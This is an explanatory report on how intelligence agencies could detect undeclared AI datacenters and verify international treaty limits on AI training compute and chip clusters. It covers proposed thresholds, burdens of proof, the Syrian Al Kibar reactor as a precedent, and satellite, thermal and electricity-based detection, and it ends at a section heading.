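# How intelligence agencies could verify limits on AI compute: confident detection, challenge inspection and disclosure

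## Compute limits and the part intelligence agencies would play

A compute limit is a rule in an international agreement that caps the computing power used for AI. It can cap the size of a cluster of AI chips or the amount of computation a developer uses to train one AI system. Several groups of researchers have proposed such agreements because they think much more capable AI could lead to catastrophe. A state that signed one could still cheat by running an undeclared datacenter, and finding it would fall largely to other states' intelligence agencies.

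As of early December 2026, no government had signed a treaty that caps AI chips or AI training. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a non-binding call for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On the same day, President Trump took the opposite position at the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). In November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no announcement of what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

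The most detailed text to work from is a draft treaty with commentary, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers expect AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft is among the strictest proposals. They call its numbers best guesses and concede that the political will to adopt it is missing.

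### Why an agreement can get a grip on computing power

A modern AI model consists of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training means repeatedly running data through the model, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Every adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. Each of these operations is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures how much computation it used.

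Ordinary processors are far too slow to train the largest AI models. AI chips are faster because they do many multiplications at once. The Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick, manages about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Even so, the largest training runs need thousands of chips constantly exchanging results over fast connections, which is a strong reason to put them in one place. That site then needs a lot of electricity and cooling. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how AI agreements could be enforced, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling equipment to match.

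Chips are also hard to make, and few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines for them, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. Scher and colleagues add that China has an emerging supply chain. Still, unlike an agreement on ideas or software, an agreement on chips covers physical objects that can be counted, starting at a small number of factories.

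Scher and colleagues limit the computation used to train an AI system as a proxy for limiting what the system can do. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, and testing them is possible only once the system exists.

Compute becomes a worse proxy for ability over time because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today (a one followed by 24 zeros) would take less than 10²² in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, a measure its designers say they dislike but consider unavoidable. Any threshold in an agreement would also probably have to come down over time,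 and the smallest site worth hiding would shrink with it.

### Limits on clusters and limits on training

The draft contains both kinds of compute limit. The cluster limit applies to any set of AI chips, of any make, with more computing power than 16 H100s (16 H100-equivalents). Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second (faster than a home internet connection), or work together on one task. States may keep such clusters only in facilities that they have declared and opened to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would exceed the limit by accident.

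The draft sets two main thresholds for training. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over code and data for review beforehand, and inspectors representing the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the agreement began. These limits are low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that year, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of the year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴.

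The limit on clusters is there to protect the limit on training. Nobody can see a FLOP total from outside, but a small cluster needs a long time to accumulate one. Scher and colleagues assume chips that run 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and that do useful work half the time. Sixteen H100s then deliver

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second,

which reaches 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A cheat who stayed under the cluster limit could do some training that should have been supervised, but would find prohibited training impractically slow. Splitting the work over many small clusters is the obvious way round, and the draft forbids both that and research into methods for doing it.

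Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give figures. The cap on training compute is 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in a second proposal and 10²⁷ in the remaining two. Those last two also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Where the cap falls in this thousandfold range determines what an intelligence agency has to look for. The table extends the calculation above to larger clusters. Its assumptions are optimistic, especially for big clusters, so real runs would take longer.

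| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A state would have to hide roughly 100,000 chips to break a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP within a few months, but only a hundred to break a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites become much harder to find once they hold fewer than about 10,000 chips. A strict ceiling therefore makes violations much harder to detect, but it leaves more margin if dangerous abilities turn up earlier than expected, which is the reason Scher and colleagues give for theirs.

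### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting evidence, verification means judging whether that evidence shows compliance, and enforcement is what the other parties do about a breach. Writers on arms control often use these terms loosely, but the differences matter here.

Suppose a satellite photographs a new electrical substation and a row of large chillers beside a warehouse. Taking the photograph is monitoring. Analysts who conclude from it and other evidence that the warehouse probably holds an undeclared cluster are doing verification. If their government then imposes sanctions, that is enforcement. Analysts can misjudge good evidence, and a government may not act even when their judgement is correct. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and say that they leave the response unspecified. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would start with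 diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project.

Under the draft, a Coalition Technical Body receives declarations and coordinates inspections, and it answers to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Both countries also run their own verification efforts, built on their existing intelligence services, and the Technical Body must share everything it learns with them, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues believe that neither government would accept anything less. The two governments could therefore reach different verdicts on the same evidence, since each would apply its own standards of proof.

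### Declared and undeclared sites

Inspectors would have many ways to check a declared site. Each state would have to submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the draft agreement taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. Inspectors could count the chips against the register, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Many of these methods are immature, so the draft includes a crude fallback. If the Technical Body cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

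The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive declared sites, relying more on automated methods and less on physical access, because armies and intelligence agencies also own computing clusters and will not want foreigners walking through them. Governments would not accept the draft without some provision like this, but the provision also gives a state a reason to label a site sensitive.

All of these methods require inspectors to know where a facility is. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into preventing misuse of monitored chips, making sure that new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the relevant sites get smaller. If it fails, inspectors will see only the computing power that states choose to show them.

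To find chips at home, a government can require owners to report them, go through distributors' sales records, question the technicians who build datacenters, and send in the police. These tools should work well against a company that is dodging the rules. They are of little use when the government itself is hiding the site, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state might deliberately undermine its own search. Other countries then have to rely on what they can learn without its help, from satellites, intercepted communications, human sources, records of chip sales, and insiders willing to talk. The draft offers such insiders legal protection and asylum. It does not give the Technical Body its own spy service, and Scher and colleagues say one with the required capability would be unprecedented. They count on states to share what they find, as some have done by giving satellite images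 and documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the means to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded in August with 23 recommendations for the government. One is that intelligence agencies should develop unilateral means of monitoring AI compute. IFP says they should use intercepted signals, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and an accounting of the chip supply chain to learn where foreign competitors keep large quantities of compute and how they use it.

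IFP gives two reasons. First, as noted above, technical checks at known datacenters are worth little unless each side is highly confident that the other has no large unreported ones. Second, by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on technical methods for verifying AI use, and governments might want a deal before those methods are ready. IFP expects that intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the work of certifying that the other side complies.

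IFP does not advocate the kind of ban that Scher and colleagues propose, and it warns against slowing AI development lightly. Both groups rely on intelligence agencies despite their different aims, which is some evidence that the need for the agencies does not depend on one particular treaty. It does not show that the agencies could meet that need. IFP compares the task to the way US agencies track nuclear material in support of the IAEA, but it does not estimate how small a datacenter they could find.

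### The legal standing of national technical means

In arms control, a state's own methods of watching others from outside are called national technical means. The draft lists satellite, aerial, cyber and signals collection, thermal imaging and other remote sensing among them, but not human spies.

States normally try to frustrate foreign surveillance, but since the 1970s arms control treaties have protected surveillance used to verify compliance. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check each other's compliance using national technical means, such as satellites, and not to interfere with each other's use of them. Scher and colleagues find similar language in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the 1996 nuclear test ban and the 2010 New START treaty. A party that blinded or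 jammed a satellite used for this purpose would be breaking the treaty, even if it complied with the treaty's limits on weapons.

Article X of the draft applies this language to AI. Each party would use its national technical means to check compliance and would not interfere with those of the other parties. Each would also promise not to deliberately conceal anything in a way that impedes these checks. The promise on concealment could matter a good deal in a dispute, because a state that camouflaged a cooling plant would be in breach even if nobody could yet show what the plant was cooling.

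Both promises are imprecise. The draft protects national technical means only when states use them in line with generally recognised principles of international law. Satellite observation clearly meets that condition. Breaking into another country's computer networks may not, although the draft names cyber methods, and a government seems unlikely to leave a foreign intruder in its systems because a treaty requires it. "Deliberate concealment" is also harder to define for chips than for missiles. Missile silos and submarines are in the open at least some of the time, where a cover over them is conspicuous. AI chips are always kept indoors, so a state that put them in an ordinary-looking warehouse could deny that it was concealing them.

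## What has to be established: a building, its chips or a violation

An intelligence agency that reports a covert datacenter is making several claims at once. A covert datacenter is a facility that holds more AI chips than the agreement allows without declaration and that its host state has not declared. The agency could be right about the building and wrong about the chips inside it. It could also be right about the chips and then learn that the state had declared them. Accusing the state of training a prohibited AI system takes a further step. That makes four propositions:

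1. The site is a datacenter.
2. It holds AI chips above the limit.
3. The host state has not declared it, and no exemption applies.
4. The chips are doing prohibited work.

### Evidence for each proposition

Outside observation helps most with the first proposition. Heavy power lines and large chillers suggest a datacenter, although some factories have them too. They reveal little about the kind of computing inside. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, but a 10-megawatt building could also hold ordinary servers that store photographs and run websites. Power use gives at best a ceiling on the number of AI chips. It can't help verify a limit as low as 16 H100-equivalents, because 16 H100s would use less than 0.2 percent of that building's electricity.

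Establishing that the building contains the chips requires evidence about the chips themselves, such as purchase records, photographs of the server racks, or the word of a technician who installed them. Each kind of evidence has gaps. For example, a purchase record can show that a buyer received 5,000 chips, but not that they are still together or in this building.

To establish a violation, an agency has to compare the site with the register of declared clusters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues guarantees full access to the register only to the United States and China. Any other party that found a suspicious site might have to ask the Coalition Technical Body whether it was listed. States update the register only every 90 days, so an unlisted site may be one that hasn't been added yet.

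The fourth is the hardest to establish from outside, since the same chips can run an existing AI system or train a new one. At a declared site, inspectors could measure network traffic or rerun a sample of the work. At a hidden site, the accuser can do neither and needs an intercepted message, access to the site's computers, or an insider. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes human, cyber and signals intelligence among six possible layers of verification but calls its effectiveness unclear.

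### How the uncertainties multiply

Suppose analysts have studied a site and reached the following judgements. The numbers are invented for illustration. They put the probability that it is a datacenter at 0.95. If it is a datacenter, the probability that it holds AI chips above the limit is 0.8. If it does, the probability that the site is undeclared and not exempt is 0.9. If all of that is true, the probability that the chips are doing prohibited work is 0.6. The first three propositions are then all true with probability

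0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68,

and all four with probability

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.41.

Each judgement is more likely than not to be right, but the full accusation is more likely to be wrong. The same numbers also give the chance of each way the accusation could fail.

| What the site turns out to be (illustration) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Not a datacenter | 5% |
| A datacenter without AI chips above the limit | 19% |
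| An AI cluster that is declared or exempt | 8% |
| An undeclared cluster doing no prohibited work | 27% |
| An undeclared cluster doing prohibited work | 41% |

The calculation works only if each probability assumes that the earlier propositions are true. The same evidence is often relevant to several propositions. A camouflaged cooling plant, for example, makes it more likely both that the building holds AI chips and that the state has not declared them. Analysts who judge each proposition separately and multiply the results could make the case look weaker than it is.

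The breakdown also shows which new evidence would be most useful. Proof that the building is a datacenter would raise the figure only from 68 to 72 percent, while proof that it holds AI chips above the limit would settle the first two propositions and raise it to 90 percent. A good photograph of the server racks would therefore be far more useful than a sharper satellite image of the roof.

### The wording of the agreement sets the burden of proof

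Whether an accuser must prove the fourth proposition, about what the chips compute, depends on what the agreement prohibits. An agreement that capped only the computation used in a training run would require this proof, because owning chips would break no rule. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits keeping a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility, so the first three propositions are enough. In the illustration, the same evidence supports an accusation at 68 percent confidence under the draft and 41 percent under the training cap.

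Baker and colleagues describe another way to reduce what has to be proved. A state with something to hide may refuse to cooperate, so nobody observes the underlying violation. An agreement could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation.

Under rules of this kind, a state can be in breach without having done anything dangerous. The 27 percent in the table represents undeclared clusters that do no prohibited work, perhaps because they run existing AI systems or simulate the weather, and all of them would break the rules. That is easier to defend when declaring a site does a state little harm. If declaration exposes military or commercial secrets, a state could have an innocent reason to avoid it, and other governments may be reluctant to punish what looks like a paperwork lapse.

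The draft partly reflects this in its rules on the most drastic responses, which include sabotage and military strikes. Those require credible evidence of activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft presumes such an aim when unauthorised AI development exceeds the training limits, but not when a state merely fails to declare its chips. On a strict reading, an undeclared cluster is enough to establish a breach but not to justify a military strike, so a government considering force would still have to address the fourth proposition.

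### Hard cases

**A military site.** The draft does not exempt armed forces from declaring their clusters. Its definition covers any set of chips above the limit that someone could configure for AI, and it gives "every supercomputer" as an example. An undeclared military supercomputer would therefore be a breach even if it only simulated aircraft. If a government negotiated an exemption for military computing, the third proposition would change, because its accusers would have to show that the exemption did not apply. That could mean proving what the site was for, and Scher and colleagues doubt that states can always gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities.

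A cryptocurrency mine can look much like an AI datacenter from outside, since both contain thousands of processors that need power and cooling. Whether those processors count as AI chips depends on the currency. Bitcoin miners use chips designed for a single calculation, which are useless for training AI. Miners of some other currencies use graphics processors, which the draft counts as AI chips. The draft also counts chips in the same place as one cluster even if they are not connected, so a large enough mine of graphics processors would be an undeclared cluster even if no one had ever used it for AI. An accuser who knew only that the site was a mine would not know whether it broke the rules.

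Suppose a company has built an undeclared cluster without its government's knowledge. International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the state's own, but a state can take on a duty to prevent that conduct and be responsible for failing. Under the draft, each party "ensures" that all clusters in its jurisdiction are in declared facilities. Read literally, this puts the government in breach whether or not it knew. Each party also promises to prohibit training above the limits and not to "permit" it, but a government could argue that it cannot permit training it does not know about. The government might also point out that the draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and accumulation of loose chips.

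The accuser could thus establish a breach without proving that the government was involved, although it would need that proof to accuse the government of cheating deliberately. Under the draft, a state that discovers a training run above the limits must report and halt it. If the accuser told the government about such a run at the site and the government did neither, it could no longer plead ignorance.

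**Many small sites used as one.** The four propositions assume that the accuser can judge one site at a time. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) warns that a regulator who finds one small site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training operation. The draft already forbids such an operation, because chips that work together on one task count as one cluster. But if each site is below the limit, the accuser has to prove that the sites work together, which again requires showing what the chips are doing.

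The draft's designers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responded by adding a memory limit to the definition. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. Some sites that used to fall outside the definition now meet it on their own. At those sites, an inspector can establish a breach by identifying and counting the chips, without tracing any connection to other sites. The change does not help with sites below both limits, where MIRI relies partly on inspections that might uncover links to the rest of the network and partly on whistleblowers among the many technicians such an operation would need.

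### Al Kibar: a reactor without a proven weapons programme

Syria's secret nuclear reactor shows how confidence can differ between parts of an accusation. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building, near Al Kibar in the eastern desert, on 6 September 2007. On 24 April 2008 American officials told reporters what they had known about it. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), sets out the evidence in the order it came in.

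From 2001 American agencies learned of dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. By 2003 they judged that these were probably nuclear-related, but they did not know where any joint project was. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region, searched satellite images of the area, and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

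The images did not show what the building was. It was already complete on the outside, and Syria had added thin walls and a false roof that hid its shape. The officials said it had none of the visible features they would expect of a reactor, such as a massive electrical supply, ventilation or cooling system.

In spring 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, which resolved the question. Some showed the inside of the building during construction, including a steel-lined concrete vessel and the vertical tubes that hold control rods and fuel. The arrangement closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. To show that the photographs were of this building, analysts compared the windows, doors and wall openings in them with those in the satellite images, and they matched.

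US intelligence officials had given President Bush four conclusions and a level of confidence for each. Confidence here describes the evidence behind a conclusion, not how likely the conclusion is. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had been cooperating on nuclear matters. At the time of the Israeli strike, they had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, and later events raised that confidence. They had low confidence that the reactor was meant to supply a nuclear weapons programme.

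The officials still concluded, largely by elimination, that the reactor was meant for weapons. The site had no power lines to carry electricity away, and they considered it less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. That left plutonium production, for which they could see no purpose except weapons. But a weapons programme also needs a bomb design and a plant for reprocessing, which means extracting the plutonium from used fuel. The officials had no physical evidence of either. When a reporter objected that the reactor made no sense without reprocessing, one of them agreed.

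Syria's behaviour after the strike did not change this. Syrian crews, working partly at night and under tarpaulins, demolished what was left of the building and buried the remains. The White House (2008) said the cover-up had strengthened its confidence that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Yet an intelligence official, asked by a reporter whether confidence in the weapons conclusion had risen since the strike, said it had not. A cover-up is good evidence that a state is hiding something, but weaker evidence of what the hidden thing was for.

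Showing that Syria had broken its obligations did not require proof that it wanted a bomb. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quoted Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, as saying that Syria had to report the planning and construction of any nuclear facility. A secret reactor was therefore a breach whatever its purpose, and the officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an undeclared AI cluster would also be a breach, whatever its purpose.

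The building's purpose still mattered for the response. The American officials explained that Israel had acted because it considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence. Syria's failure to report the building would hardly have been reason enough to bomb it.

Confirmation from the IAEA took another 18 years and a change of government in Syria. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*, a confidential IAEA report of 1 September 2026 describes cooling infrastructure at the site "consistent with a nuclear reactor". The report also concludes that the former government failed to report nuclear material, facilities and activities. Inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal at a second location, 55 tons of it in fuel rods. Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026) says Syrian officials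 denied any military intent. Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật*, a Vietnamese news report, says it is still unclear whether Syria ever sought nuclear weapons.

### Claiming that no hidden site exists

An agreement also needs evidence that states are complying, because they will be reluctant to limit their own AI if they suspect that others are cheating. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking how known datacenters use their chips from verifying that no state has a hidden AI datacenter, or a large scattered collection of chips, that it could use for violations.

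Finding nothing is weak evidence unless the search would probably have found something. Syria began building its reactor around 2001, and American analysts identified the building in satellite images only after learning from the 2005 indications which region to search. An agency that declared Syria free of hidden reactors in 2004 would have been wrong. Soha reports that Syria disclosed the location of the uranium to the IAEA only in July 2026. Other governments may have had evidence that the IAEA lacked before then, since Israel reportedly bombed the entrances to what may be the same site in late 2024.

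How much a fruitless search should reassure a government can be calculated. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a state has a hidden site of a certain size. Let *d* be the probability that the search would find such a site if it existed. Assume also that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the site exists is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

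The table applies this formula with *p* = 0.2 for every size. All its numbers are invented, but the chances of detection follow Scher and colleagues' rough ranking. They consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably also relatively easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

| Size of hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Chance that the search would find it (illustration) | Probability that it exists after the search finds nothing |
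|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

The search reduces the suspicion from 20 percent to about 1 percent for the largest sites but barely changes it for the smallest. Reporting only that "we found no covert datacenter" would combine a strong finding with a nearly worthless one. An agency can support a narrower claim, for example that a country probably had no hidden site above 10,000 H100-equivalents in June. Such a claim has to give the area searched and a date, because a state can install more chips later. In 2008, one of the American officials specified the area when he said only that there was no reprocessing plant "in the region of al Kibar".

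*d* is the difficult number to obtain. An agency could estimate it by asking its analysts to find declared datacenters without looking at the register. The result would probably be too optimistic, since the owners of declared sites have not tried to hide them. A good result for single large sites also would not apply to the same number of chips spread over many small ones.

The smallest site that a search can reliably find also has to be small enough for the limit in the agreement. If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, a search that reliably finds every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be quite reassuring, because a site of that size would need about three years to reach the limit. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the same search would miss a site with 100 chips, which could reach the limit in four months.

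## What a hidden datacenter reveals to outside observers

An intelligence agency can search for a hidden datacenter by looking for traces of its building, electricity use, waste heat, chip purchases and staff. Most of these traces are fainter at sites with fewer chips, so methods that work well on the largest sites can fail on small ones.

### Satellite images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, describes what to look for in satellite images of sites that draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area and has a flat, often pale roof. Nearby there may be an electrical substation, rows of backup generators that resemble shipping containers, and cooling equipment. Cooling towers have fans several feet across, which are easy to make out. Air-cooled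 chillers are boxes with much smaller fans, which are generally clear only in the sharpest commercial images.

None of these features is decisive. A warehouse can have the same roof, although it normally has trucks and loading areas around its edges. A substation beside a large hall may serve the factory next door. Some datacenters also lack the usual features. In hot countries the substation may be indoors, and some of Amazon's designs show no clear cooling equipment. Images taken from outside a finished building also don't show the chips inside.

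Once analysts know where to look, photographs can reveal a datacenter's construction progress and power capacity. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new datacenter in Ajman were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. At Colossus, xAI's datacenter in Memphis, the local utility had published the planned capacity of one substation. From a similar-looking substation on the other side of the site, analysts inferred another 150 megawatts, which matched what the utility later announced.

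Both sites were public knowledge, but the Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite imagery poorly suited to finding unknown ones, because the buildings may be too generic to recognise. Epoch AI, a research institute with a public database of the largest AI datacenters, finds them using news, satellite images and its own earlier research, according to its *Methodology*. Its staff then use images, permits and company documents to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the institute's warning that some sites will be so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them, and a covert datacenter would presumably be one of those.

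The best time to photograph a datacenter is during construction. Clearing, foundations and steelwork change a large area over many months, and before the roof goes on, an image may show how many rows of server racks the builders have planned for. Once the site is running, little changes outside except the cars. Analysts who missed the construction can check archived images, but they need a reason to look at that site.

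The main advantage of satellites is that they need no permission from the host state. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail, but a state can close its airspace to them, and their pictures still show only the exterior.

### A test of automated search

No team of analysts could examine every building in a large country, so a search would need software to pick out candidates. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier designed to tell datacenters from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every datacenter above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

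Their claim that detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, depends heavily on this result. They do not say how Clymer chose the sites or how many were above 10 megawatts. That number matters because a mediocre classifier could get a perfect score on a few sites. The table treats the sites as a random sample and gives the lowest true detection rate consistent with a perfect score. By the usual standard, a rate is ruled out if it would produce a perfect score less than 5 percent of the time.

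| Sites tested, all of them found | Lowest detection rate that fits the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |

The four misses are weak evidence too. A classifier that could find half of all such small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They write that it suggests open researchers can find sites of 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

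Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate for the classifier, although a search depends on it as much as on the detection rate. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an agency runs a classifier over 100,000 industrial and commercial buildings, one of which contains a hidden cluster. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary buildings, the agency gets about 1,000 false leads and at best one real one, and needs other evidence to sort through them. Accordingly, they describe satellite surveillance as a first filter that needs corroboration.

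### Heat and electricity

Scher and colleagues expect large datacenters to stand out in thermal images because their chips produce so much waste heat. There is still little evidence for this. SatVu (2025), a commercial satellite operator, published a thermal image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 metres per pixel, which it says reveals activity at the cooling systems and substations. But the site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and warm cooling equipment doesn't distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI cluster. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal imagery of datacenters as a subject for future research.

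Electricity records show how much power a customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use more by day than by night, while a datacenter's demand is nearly constant. Cold stores, chemical plants, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also have nearly constant demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 domestic cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The mines average 75 megawatts each, several times what 10,000 H100s would need.

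Only the utility has these records, and a government hiding a datacenter has no reason to let the utility share them. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. Such sharing would help find a company's illegal cluster in a cooperative country.

Outsiders may not need the records to find very large sites. Scher and colleagues note that a datacenter with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants with similar power needs. They consider it unlikely that any large datacenter today depends on buried lines. But the owners of those datacenters had no reason to hide them, so this is weaker evidence about what a state would do if it wanted to hide one.

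Other instruments can detect the vibration and noise of cooling equipment or the electromagnetic emissions of computers. They could be especially useful for underground sites, where cameras are of little help. Because the sensors must be close to the building, they would not help an agency that did not know where to look, and Koopmanschap and Barten class them as a way to confirm a suspicion.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

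Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the datacenter size at which each method stops working. The table gives their estimates for physical detection, with power figures based on the H100.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Typical cooling | Detection without concealment | Effect of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large industrial plant | Reliable by satellite | Difficult to hide, but cannot be ruled out |
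| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Mostly reliable | Cannot be ruled out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outside feature | Little left to conceal |

Most of Koopmanschap and Barten's argument concerns cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s usually sheds its heat through an array of tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, yet the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller buildings do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Three percent of smaller buildings is still a great many, although they note that some buildings have only small rooftop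 units, which look different.

A datacenter with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are the size of ordinary commercial air conditioners. Packaged air conditioners are installed on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

The smaller the datacenter an agency is looking for, the more sites it has to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate probably misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. The smallest datacenters are also hard to distinguish from millions of other businesses that use similar amounts of electricity. An agency could plausibly investigate a thousand suspicious sites one by one, but not a million.

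These breaking points will move as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a database entry updated in September 2026, estimates that Google's datacenter in Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, which would reduce the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would then need about 4.4 megawatts. Clymer's sample had no sites in that range, and cooling towers may no longer be worth building at that size. If outsiders can still reliably find only sites of at least 10 megawatts, the smallest site they can find will hold nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents.

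Size is also difficult to measure from outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI counted the cooling units at Colossus and estimated its power at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts; the published figure was 300. An estimate this rough can distinguish a huge datacenter from a medium one. But at one kilowatt per H100, the range spans 300,000 chips, so inspectors would have to count the chips to find out whether a declared site held 10,000 more than its register listed.

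### Chip accounts

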